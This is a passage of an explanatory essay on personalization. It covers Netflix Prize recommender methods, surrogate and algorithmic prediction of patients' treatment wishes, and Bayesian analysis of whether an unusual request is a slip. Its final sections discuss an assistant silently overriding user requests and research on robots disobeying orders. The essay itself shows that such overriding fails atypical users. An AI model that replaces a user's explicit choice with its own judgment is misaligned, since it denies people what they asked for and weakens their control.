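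The loss also varied by task. With one version of PPOpt, the task score fell from 9.56 to 9.30 on multiple-choice science questions and from 8.28 to 7.50 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. When a prompt already specifies an answer's length and format, a profile can add little, and a remembered preference for bullet points may conflict with what the user has just asked for.

An assistant can learn to leave out irrelevant personal information. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on their annotators' judgements of which facts about a user were relevant. The share of the model's selected facts that most annotators also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%. Before training, the model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. Afterwards, it treated the question as a request for a basic definition, which her creativity didn't affect.

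## What recommender systems found about average and individual taste

Online shops and film services were estimating individual tastes long before AI assistants existed. A *recommender system* uses records of what people have watched, bought or rated to decide what to show each of them. These records are unusually good for separating average taste from individual taste because they cover thousands of people reacting to the same items.

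### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to whoever could predict other ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The contest ended in July 2009. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that two teams had the same error to four decimal places, so the prize went to the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

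Netflix measured accuracy by *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. RMSE is expressed in stars and gives large mistakes extra weight. The test ratings came from at most the last nine films each customer had rated, so occasional raters counted nearly as much as enthusiasts.

Most methods built on a *baseline predictor*, which takes no account of what kind of film it is or what kinds of film the customer likes:

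predicted rating = overall mean + film offset + user offset

Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, gives an example in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009). The overall mean is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above it, and a customer called Joe rates films 0.3 lower than average. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3, or 3.9 stars. The overall mean plus the film offset is the item mean, and the user offset is the person signal.

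Koren's simplest estimate of a user offset is the sum of how far the user's ratings were above or below expectation, divided by the number of ratings plus 10. Someone who has rated ten films, each 1 star higher than expected, gets an offset of 0.5. This is the shrinkage formula again, with the noise variance ten times the variance of the stable differences between people. For film offsets, the added constant is 25 instead of 10.

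More elaborate baselines let the offsets change over time. A film's offset can change about every ten weeks. A customer's can change every day, because the ratings someone gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. Koren suggests that this clustering may reflect the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account.

*Matrix factorization* adds a term for the match between the customer and the film:

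predicted rating = baseline + p_u · q_i

The list q_i gives film i's score on each factor, and p_u gives how much customer u likes films that score high on that factor. Their dot product, the match between film and customer, is the same kind of weighted sum as in factorized reward models. Suppose the two factors are romance and suspense, and Joe's weights are −0.5 and 0.6. *Titanic* scores 1.0 on romance and 0.2 on suspense, so its match with Joe is −0.38, which lowers the prediction from 3.9 to 3.52. A heist film with a baseline of 3.3 scores 0 and 0.9, so its match is 0.54, which raises the prediction to 3.84. The model therefore predicts that Joe will prefer the heist film, even though the average customer would prefer *Titanic*.

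As with those reward models, training finds the factors itself and penalises large values, so predictions for a customer who has rated few films stay close to the baseline. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) plots the two most important factors in the Netflix data. The first runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films to more serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream, formulaic films to quirky independent ones, with *The Wizard of Oz* in the middle of both.

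The leading teams needed no outside information about the films. Feuerverger and colleagues report that adding databases of such information generally did not improve predictions, perhaps because there were enough ratings to contain it already.

### How much of a rating is personal

The prediction errors in the table come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021), the review by Feuerverger and colleagues, and Koren's account of the winning entry. The last column shows the percentage by which each method reduces squared error compared with always predicting the overall mean. This is roughly the share of the variance in ratings that the method explains.

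| Prediction based on | RMSE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Customer's average | 1.0651 | 11% |
| Film's average | 1.0533 | 13% |
| Film and user offsets | 0.9841 | 24% |
| Offsets and rating scales that change over time | 0.9555 | 28% |
| Netflix's own system, Cinematch | 0.9514 | 29% |
| As two rows above, plus number of ratings that day | 0.9278 | 33% |
| Matrix factorization with offsets and time | 0.876 | 40% |
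| Grand-prize level | 0.8563 | 43% |

Some of these figures come from different held-out sets of ratings, but the sets were very similar. For example, using each film's average rating as the prediction gave an error of 1.0528 on one set and 1.0540 on another.

The best baseline explains 33% of the variance. Reaching the grand-prize level requires explaining another 10 points, which leaves 57% unexplained. Koren notes that the baseline without the daily count was almost as accurate as Cinematch, although it had no information about which kinds of film anyone liked. Adding the count made it clearly better.

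For choosing which film to recommend, individual taste seems to matter nearly as much as average taste, rather than only a third as much. The 33% includes each customer's own offset, which can't affect that choice. The film's average does affect it, and explains 13% by itself.

The 10 points for individual taste also depend on what the baseline contains. Koren believes that the number of ratings a customer gives in a day helps the baseline because people who rate many films at once do so from memory. Those who loved a popular film remember to rate it, while those who disliked it have often forgotten it, so its ratings on such days are too high. Most of the benefit disappears once the model includes the match between customer and film, which suggests that the count partly captured individual taste. Without the count, the gap between the baseline and the grand-prize level is 14 points. With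 only fixed film and user offsets, the gap is 18 points, though some of that comes from changes over time.

Part of the unexplained 57% is noise. Feuerverger and colleagues note that people's inconsistency limits the accuracy of any system, and they think the winning teams came close to the best possible result with these data. But the amount of noise can't be measured from the data, because they contain at most one rating per customer for each film. The rest could be lasting preferences that a customer's other ratings don't reveal, or that too few other customers share for a model to learn. When researchers repeated survey questions, most of each person's deviation from the average was stable, so there is little reason to treat everything a film model misses as noise.

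### From predicted ratings to recommendations

The error at the grand-prize level is only 0.07 stars lower than that of the best baseline. In *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, Koren and Bell say there is evidence that such small improvements can noticeably change the quality of the first few recommendations.

The arithmetic of squared errors makes this less surprising. For the RMSE to fall from 0.9278 to 0.8563, the new model's predictions must typically differ from the baseline by about 0.36 stars, the square root of 0.9278² − 0.8563². Koren and Bell report that film offsets have a standard deviation of 0.48, so the adjustments for individual taste are about three quarters as large as the differences between films. If the adjustments and the offsets are independent and both follow bell curves, only about four of a customer's ten best matches among 1,000 films would also be in the average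 customer's top ten.

The first few recommendations matter most because people don't look far. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that a typical member reviews 10 to 20 titles before losing interest. A member is therefore unlikely to reach a film ranked 200th, even if it would be perfect for her.

A model can also lower its error without making better recommendations. If it gets better at telling one-star films from two-star films, its score improves, but a sensible system would recommend neither. The contest also tested predictions only on films that people had decided to rate, whereas a recommender has to consider the whole catalogue, including films the customer would never have picked. Koren and Bell stress that people choose which films to rate deliberately, and that knowing which films someone has rated, whatever the number of stars, makes predictions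 more accurate.

Netflix never used the winning solution. Boykis writes in the newsletter *Normcore Tech* that this was partly because the benefit didn't justify the engineering effort and partly because Netflix's business had changed.

### What a list of popular titles achieves

The simplest alternative to personalization is a *popularity baseline*, which shows everyone the same most-watched titles. It is often hard to beat because people's choices overlap. In the Netflix Prize data, the 1,000 most-rated films made up less than 6% of the catalogue but received 62.5% of the ratings. When lists are scored on whether they include films that people went on to watch, a list of popular films will do well without any information about the person.

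Such a test favours popular titles, since people can only watch what they have come across. Measuring what personalization adds requires estimating what people would have watched if the system had shown them something else. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues did this in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), using a choice model of Netflix viewing in which a title's utility depends partly on the viewer's tastes and partly on whether Netflix recommends it.

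According to gentic.news' *Netflix Study Quantifies the True Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a model predicts that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a popularity list, and by 4% if it used matrix factorization instead. Matrix factorization, a technique from the 2000s, would thus keep about two thirds of the current system's advantage over the popularity list. Most of the extra viewing came from matching titles to people rather than from simply showing them titles. Personalization helped moderately popular titles most, because the biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone anyway and very obscure titles have few potential viewers.

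These percentages are predictions, since Netflix did not switch off personalization to obtain them. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, among viewers and titles with the same recorded characteristics, Netflix recommends titles effectively at random. If Netflix's system detects something about a viewer's taste that their model doesn't include, the model will count viewing that would have happened anyway as an effect of the recommendation. They used a randomized experiment only to measure how viewers switch between titles. Most of them were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company.

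Even if the 12% is accurate, it measures how much people watch, which may differ from how much they enjoy what they watch. It is also an average over all viewers, and a popularity list may suit someone with typical tastes almost perfectly but offer very little to someone who watches only silent films.

Popular options can also run out. Unlike a streamed film, a hotel can serve only a limited number of people at once, and the best-known hotels tend to fill up first. In *Recommending without Short Head*, Cremonesi, Garzotto and colleagues studied recommendations restricted to less popular items, with tourism as an example. They found evidence that personalized recommendations may become more useful as popular options run out. An assistant booking a room at the last minute may therefore need to know more about its user than one booking months ahead.

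### Why unusual tastes are harder to serve

*Popularity bias* is a system's tendency to recommend popular items more often than a user's tastes justify. Some of it comes from reasonable caution about items with few ratings. The film with the fewest ratings in the Netflix data had three. If all three had been 5 stars and the overall mean were 3.6, the film's offset from that mean in Koren's simplest baseline would be 3 × 1.4 / (3 + 25), or 0.15. A film with 10,000 ratings that average 4.2 would have an offset of about 0.6, so it would rank much higher.

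For most customers, this order is right, because three enthusiastic ratings are weak evidence that a film has broad appeal. But a customer who shares those three people's taste needs the match term to correct the order, and that term also has too little data on the film. The penalty on large values keeps a rarely rated film's factors close to zero, so the model has little basis for predicting that it would suit her. Rating hundreds more films would improve the model's estimate of her taste, but not its estimates of the obscure films she hasn't seen.

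Training also minimises the total error over all ratings, most of which are for popular films. Learning what separates one silent comedy from another therefore reduces the error much less than learning distinctions that matter to many customers. In effect, a customer with unusual tastes gets predictions based on the tastes of people unlike her.

Systems that learn from viewing or purchase records also have little evidence of what people dislike, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. A viewer who never watched a film may have rejected it or never noticed it. A system that treats every unwatched film as unappealing will recommend obscure films less, which leaves people with fewer chances to watch them.

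Personalization can still serve unusual tastes better than a popularity list does. RTInsights' *How Machine Learning Fuels Your Netflix Addiction* quotes a Netflix paper reporting that the company's recommender spreads viewing over many more titles, and more evenly, than an unpersonalized system would. In simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, both of the simpler systems also reduced the variety of what people watched. A customer with unusual tastes may therefore gain from personalization and still get worse recommendations than a typical customer. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could easily miss this, because two systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how strongly they favour best-sellers.

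### What carries over to assistants

A good model of the average makes it easier to learn about the individual. Koren used baselines to remove patterns that had nothing to do with a customer's taste in films, so that the match term could be fitted to cleaner data. If a customer gives unusually high ratings one day, that day's offset accounts for the increase, and the estimate of the customer's tastes hardly changes. Similarly, an assistant could treat one evening of curt messages as a passing mood rather than a lasting preference for short answers.

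Old evidence also seems to be worth keeping. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) reports that predictions were most accurate when older ratings were given as much weight as newer ones. People's tastes and their use of the rating scale did change over the years, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings still showed which films tend to appeal to the same people. An assistant that discards last year's choices because people change may lose more than it gains. But it needs to know whose choices they were, since several members of a household may share an account.

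Other parts of the method depend on data that assistants don't have. The average Netflix customer in the dataset had rated 209 films, and the average film had more than 5,600 ratings. Every response an assistant writes, such as a letter to someone's landlord, is like a newly released film that nobody has rated. Koren and colleagues note that describing items by their attributes works better when there are no ratings. At the music service Pandora, for example, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of characteristics. A language model can do something similar for a new draft within seconds, so personalized reward models can calculate shared features from the text itself.

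Records of behaviour are an even less certain guide to what someone wants from an assistant. A viewer may let a series play on because she has fallen asleep, and a user may accept a first draft because she is late for a meeting. Neither has weighed the alternatives. If the assistant treats the user's acceptance as a preference, it may learn what she accepts when rushed and apply it to a letter she cares about.

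A film service also has to choose from a fixed catalogue. If nobody has made the film that Joe would like best, the service can't recommend it, however much it knows about him. An assistant composes its answer, so it can produce something that suits one person and hardly anyone else. Knowledge of the individual could therefore help an assistant more than the Netflix estimates suggest. The risk is also greater, because tailoring can make the answer itself worse, while recommending a film doesn't change the film.

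Finally, a film service can make many guesses at once. If each of 20 titles on a screen has an independent 10% chance of appealing to a viewer, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. The service can include a few unusual titles with little risk, because she can ignore the ones she doesn't want. An assistant that books a hotel room can make only one guess.

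## Predicting what patients would have chosen

Doctors also get only one guess when they choose a treatment for someone who is unconscious or has severe dementia. Some people write an *advance directive*, which records the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Most people never write one, and a directive may not cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a *surrogate*, normally a close relative or someone the patient chose in advance. Under the usual standard, *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. Under an alternative standard, *best interests*, the surrogate should choose the option that would be best for the patient's overall wellbeing.

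Substituted judgment relies on people close to a patient being able to tell what the patient would want. Researchers have tested whether they can, and have compared relatives' predictions with guesses based on what people generally prefer.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether a prediction is right, so they use hypothetical scenarios. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe, and is unlikely to wake up. A patient who is still well says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops in that condition, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

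*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates.

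Surrogates often err by projecting their own wishes onto the patient. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners would make much the same end-of-life decisions as they would themselves. The same researchers found in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Surrogates also tend to choose more aggressive treatment than patients want, according to research cited in *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025).

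Projection works fairly well when most people agree, but less well than following the majority. Suppose 80% of people would refuse a treatment, and each surrogate simply reports their own wish, which is unrelated to the patient's. Surrogates would be right 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, while predicting refusal for everyone would be right 80% of the time. The 68% matches the review's average by coincidence, but the example shows that surrogates could reach that accuracy without knowing anything about the individual.

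Meier and colleagues studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for medical treatment "rather" or "very" well. Almost everyone (94.6%) would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover. When asked to predict their partner's answer to this question, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest did not know. About 91% of those who made a prediction were right, so assuming that everyone would forgo treatment would have been more accurate.

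Partners did better, relative to the majority view, on two questions that divided people. One was about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), an attempt to restart the heart and breathing, which 63.3% wanted. The other was about accepting reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms, which 59.1% would do. Respondents averaged 1.9 correct predictions across all three questions, which implies that they were right about 54% of the time on these two. Always choosing the majority answer would be right about 61% of the time. But excluding people who said they had no idea raises the partners' accuracy to roughly 65%, so some of them evidently knew something about their partner that the majority view didn't contain. Respondents were overconfident, but those who felt they knew their partner's wishes very well were more accurate than those who felt they didn't.

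### A rule based on what most people want

The idea of replacing a relative's prediction with the most common preference is older than the review. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine hypothetical illnesses. The most common preference predicted the patients' choices as accurately as the surrogates they had picked.

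Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, then derived a general rule from surveys of Americans. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict acceptance when the description was positive and refusal when it was negative.

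In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The rule used no information about the patient except the prognosis, so knowing the patient appears to have given surrogates no overall advantage.

The scenarios in this comparison were probably easier than average, as the researchers suggest, since surrogates were only 68% accurate across all the studies. The researchers also had to leave out health states for which they had no data on public opinion, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule would work in those cases.

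Equal accuracy can also conceal different mistakes. In this invented example, 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it.

| | Majority rule | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for the 80 who would refuse | 80 | 70 |
| Correct predictions for the 20 who would want it | 0 | 10 |
| Total correct | 80 | 80 |

The rule is wrong about every atypical patient, while the relatives recognise half of them. The relatives predict that 20 patients want the treatment and are right about 10, so a relative's "yes" raises the probability that the patient wants it from 20% to 50%. That may be enough to justify treatment if wrongly letting someone die is worse than wrongly treating them. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether real surrogates have this advantage, but they might, which is a good reason to combine their judgement with population data instead of choosing whichever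 scores higher.

### Predictors built from surveys and personal records

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient would want a particular treatment. For example, if the patient is a highly educated man, and 90% of such men of his age and ethnicity would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the model would predict that he would probably refuse them too.

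*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's choices with a language model fine-tuned on material by or about that patient, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses, or choose between a series of imaginary options, while they were still well. Developers could repeat the medically relevant material more often during training so that it counted for more than, say, a shopping history.

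The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain they would be, and how much they would want relatives involved. One variant takes a model trained on population surveys and adapts it to the individual.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler system in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person would want CPR. They trained one model on demographics, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on more detailed information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best model was 70.6% accurate on people whose answers were not used to train it.

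This is a modest improvement on knowing the majority view. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of respondents in the same national survey wanted CPR. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same respondents. Anyone who knew that percentage could match part of the models' advantage over partners.

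The proposers of the language-model version say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite the 85% result from the interview study described earlier and suggest that such accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is relative to people's own consistency, so it isn't comparable with surrogates' 68%.

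### Whether a correct guess is enough

Some critics object to statistical prediction even when it is accurate. Suppose a retired professor would refuse antibiotics because he watched his mother decline for years and doesn't want his children to go through the same thing. A model correctly predicts his refusal from his age, sex and education. The philosophers John and Sharadin argue that relying on this prediction doesn't respect his autonomy, because it ignores the reasons and values behind his choice. On a strong version of this view, a decision on his behalf should draw only on considerations he took into account or would have.

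Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a man once told his daughter that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, she can report this without understanding why, and doctors would still respect his autonomy by acting on it. This is a good defence of using a patient's own statements, but a weaker one of a purely demographic predictor, whose evidence comes from strangers.

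A personalized predictor could also point to evidence that people can assess. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, it cites an old email in which the patient wrote about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it made its prediction. But the email is relevant either way, and the family can judge whether the patient meant it seriously.

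It is then unclear why anyone would need the model's prediction as well as the email. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, people can use it directly, and if there isn't, a personalized predictor has to fall back on population patterns. This seems too simple, since finding one email among thousands is useful, and many weak clues might together support a prediction that none could support alone. But falling back on population patterns is a serious worry, because the digital twins described earlier gave answers closer to the model's defaults than to those of the people they represented. Earp and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a technical problem that better training may solve, but only a test on medical choices can establish whether it does.

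Patients with unusual convictions have the most to lose when predictions are based on what most people want. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority would be wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, including people with a religious duty to preserve life. Adding religion to the model would help some of them, but not someone whose view is rare within her religion. Earp and colleagues imagine a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A personalized predictor might infer from her writing that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not, but only if she had left enough relevant writing.

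Scholars also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an intravenous drug that she needs to pursue everything she cares about. Earp and colleagues agree with the critic Schwan that a predictor should identify the treatment consistent with her deeper values rather than the choice she would actually make. But the standard tests compare predictions with people's stated choices, so a prediction that disregarded her fear would count as a mistake.

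False beliefs create the same difficulty. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated the chance that a 70-year-old given CPR outside a hospital would survive to be discharged, and people who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. An accurate model of their answers would reproduce choices that some of them might change if they knew the facts. People also change their minds for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably, so even a patient's own earlier answer may not match what they would choose now.

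### Who decides, and what gets decided

Patients may care who makes a decision as well as whether it matches their wishes. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients wanted surrogates to decide for them. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 17% to 90%) because the figure was 2% in one study and more than 57% in the other three.

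Some of this support depends on the belief that relatives know what the patient wants. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know. For those patients, a more accurate predictor would not be reason enough to take the decision away from their families. A mother might know that her son could guess wrong and still trust him to decide, or want him to have a part in her last days. Others might prefer to spare their children the decision.

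Surrogates often suffer emotional effects for months, and sometimes years, after making decisions for patients, according to a review by Wendler and Rid of 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates, covered in HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*. A prediction might reassure a daughter that her father would have wanted to stop treatment, but it could also make things worse if she disagrees with it and feels she has to justify herself against a computer. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave the final responsibility with people, but a family may find a precise-looking percentage hard to ignore once a doctor has mentioned it.

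Surrogates seem open to such help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though they thought surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. Some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

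Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. Patients have to do this before they lose the ability to decide, but users of an AI assistant can usually say at any time which decisions they would rather leave to their families, even if the assistant would predict their wishes more accurately.

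## When an assistant takes an unusual choice for a mistake

Users can usually say what they want, but they also mistype, misread and misspeak, so a request is only evidence of what the user wants. If the request is unusual enough, an assistant's knowledge of typical preferences can outweigh it.

### One request against the base rate

Suppose a hotel asks guests to choose between a smoking and a non-smoking room. In this invented example, 2% of guests want a smoking room, and 3% of all guests ask for the opposite of what they want, perhaps because they miss the "non" in "non-smoking". The table shows what 10,000 guests ask for.

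| | Ask for smoking | Ask for non-smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 guests who want smoking | 194 | 6 |
| 9,800 guests who want non-smoking | 294 | 9,506 |

The hotel receives 488 requests for smoking rooms, of which only 194 come from guests who want one. By Bayes' rule,

P(wanted, given one request) = (0.02 × 0.97) / (0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.40

An assistant that silently changes all 488 smoking-room requests to non-smoking is right 60% of the time. This raises the share of guests who get the room they want from 97% to 98%, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure would count it as an improvement. But every guest who wanted a smoking room now gets the wrong one, and nobody else does. If the assistant obeyed every request, slips would give the wrong room to 3% of the guests who wanted smoking rooms and 3% of those who wanted non-smoking rooms.

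When there are two options and everyone has the same slip rate, a single request for an option is more likely sincere than mistaken only if the share of people who want that option is higher than the slip rate. Here, 2% of people want the option and the slip rate is 3%, so the request is more likely a mistake.

A second request changes this. If the assistant asks the 488 guests to confirm, and slips are independent, about 188 of the guests who want a smoking room say yes again, along with about 9 of the others:

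P(wanted, given two requests) = (0.02 × 0.97²) / (0.02 × 0.97² + 0.98 × 0.03²) = 0.955

So the chance rises from 40% to about 96%. If the assistant then does what each guest says, about 21 of the 10,000 guests end up in the wrong room, compared with 300 if it obeys the first request and 200 if it overrides that request.

However, the same slip often happens twice. A speech recogniser that dropped the "non" once may drop it again, and a guest who misread a label may misread it the same way again. If half of the 294 guests who slipped repeat the mistake, 147 of them confirm, and the chance that a confirmed request is sincere is only 56%. If they all repeat it, the chance stays close to 40%. An assistant can make a repeated slip less likely by changing the question. Asking "Other guests will have smoked in this room. Is that all right?" gives someone who misread the label a new chance to notice,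 which "Are you sure?" may not.

The calculation also depends on how likely a slip is to produce this request. If slips were spread evenly over twenty wrong options, only 0.15% of guests would choose this one by mistake, and a single request would be sincere 93% of the time. A guest who writes "a smoking room, please, because my husband smokes and has trouble with stairs" has almost certainly not slipped, and an assistant that applies the 40% figure to her request ignores most of what she wrote.

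An overconfident prior makes the assistant even slower to accept an unusual choice. If it believed that only 0.2% of guests wanted a smoking room, it would put the chance that a guest wanted one at 6% after one request and only 68% after two.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify a mistake

The example took the slip rate as given, but a hotel would have to estimate it. Its records show only that 4.88% of guests asked for a smoking room. It would see the same figure if 2% wanted one and 3% slipped, if 4.88% wanted one and nobody slipped, or if nobody wanted one and 4.88% slipped. The chance that a request is sincere could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

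Counting confirmations helps only if the hotel knows how likely a guest who slipped once is to slip again. If slips are independent, about 197 of the 488 guests confirm in the first case, all 488 in the second and about 24 in the third. If everyone who slips once slips again, all 488 confirm in every case.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It describes a person by a *reward function*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only her behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

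Any behaviour can be explained by any reward function, given a suitable planner. Suppose Ana, the invented traveller from earlier sections, books an overnight layover whenever she can. She may like layovers and choose what she likes, hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and book by reflex. All three accounts fit every booking she has made and predict the same future bookings, so an assistant can't tell which is true by watching her for longer.

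Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help an observer rule out the second and third accounts, even though they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for "she wants nothing and acts like this" needs little more than a description of her behaviour, so it is shorter than a realistic account of her values and many biases. An account with the opposite values is about as short as the realistic one, because it only requires reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back.

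These results about simplicity are partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. The argument holds only if the language is reasonable, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People constantly judge whether others have made a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which they call *normative assumptions*. For example, someone who sees a man walk into a glass door assumes he didn't want to. She can't infer this from his behaviour alone, because a man who wanted to walk into it would do the same.

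A language model has presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, which is why it can tell that "see you on Wendesday" contains a typo. But the assumptions are about typical people, so the less someone resembles a typical person, the more of her deliberate choices a model relying on them will mistake for errors.

### When disobedience helps

An assistant that could perfectly recognise people's mistakes would serve them better if it sometimes ignored their orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how far this holds when the assistant has to learn a person's preferences from those same orders. Their paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, uses "robot" for any autonomous system.

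In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The person knows how much she cares about each feature of an action, and the robot doesn't. She usually gives the best order but sometimes errs:

P(she orders action a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

When β is close to zero, she almost never makes a mistake, and when it is very large, her orders are random. Serious mistakes are always less likely than minor ones. The robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the action that looks best. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more value, on average, the robot achieves this way than by simply obeying.

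If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Over time it learns her preferences so well that it follows her orders only when they are right. Someone who errs more can eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

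This changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with too few features to explain the person's orders disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. The robot was then more obedient than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

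Suppose an assistant compares three flights using only price and duration: 3 hours for $300, 5 hours for $250, and 7 hours for $200. If it values each flight as a weighted sum of those two features, the middle flight can never be strictly the best, because it is exactly halfway between the others on both. The assistant would then treat anyone who picked that flight as mistaken, even if she picked it because it stops in the city where her sister lives.

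How the robot estimates preferences also matters. It can choose the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, without any prior about what people usually want. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that does this, and limits how extreme its estimate can be, follows the person's first order whenever any preferences could make that order the best one. A robot that starts from a prior may reject even the first order, as the hotel's assistant does with a smoking room. An accurate prior makes the robot better on average, but a robot without one is less likely to take an unusual person's choice for a mistake.

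This obedience to first orders also provides a way to test the robot's model. The robot can obey for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and check after each order whether preferences inferred from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they would often have led it to a different one, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. With this check, the robot did better when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

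Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience for now. Their model is simple, with ten actions and preferences that never change, and the person can communicate only by giving orders. An assistant that can ask questions has less need to guess whether an order was a mistake. But the danger of a missing feature seems at least as great for real assistants, because nobody can list in advance all the reasons people have for what they want.

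### Models that expect people to be rational

A language model's assumptions about how people err may be wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 with records of human choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems. The standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

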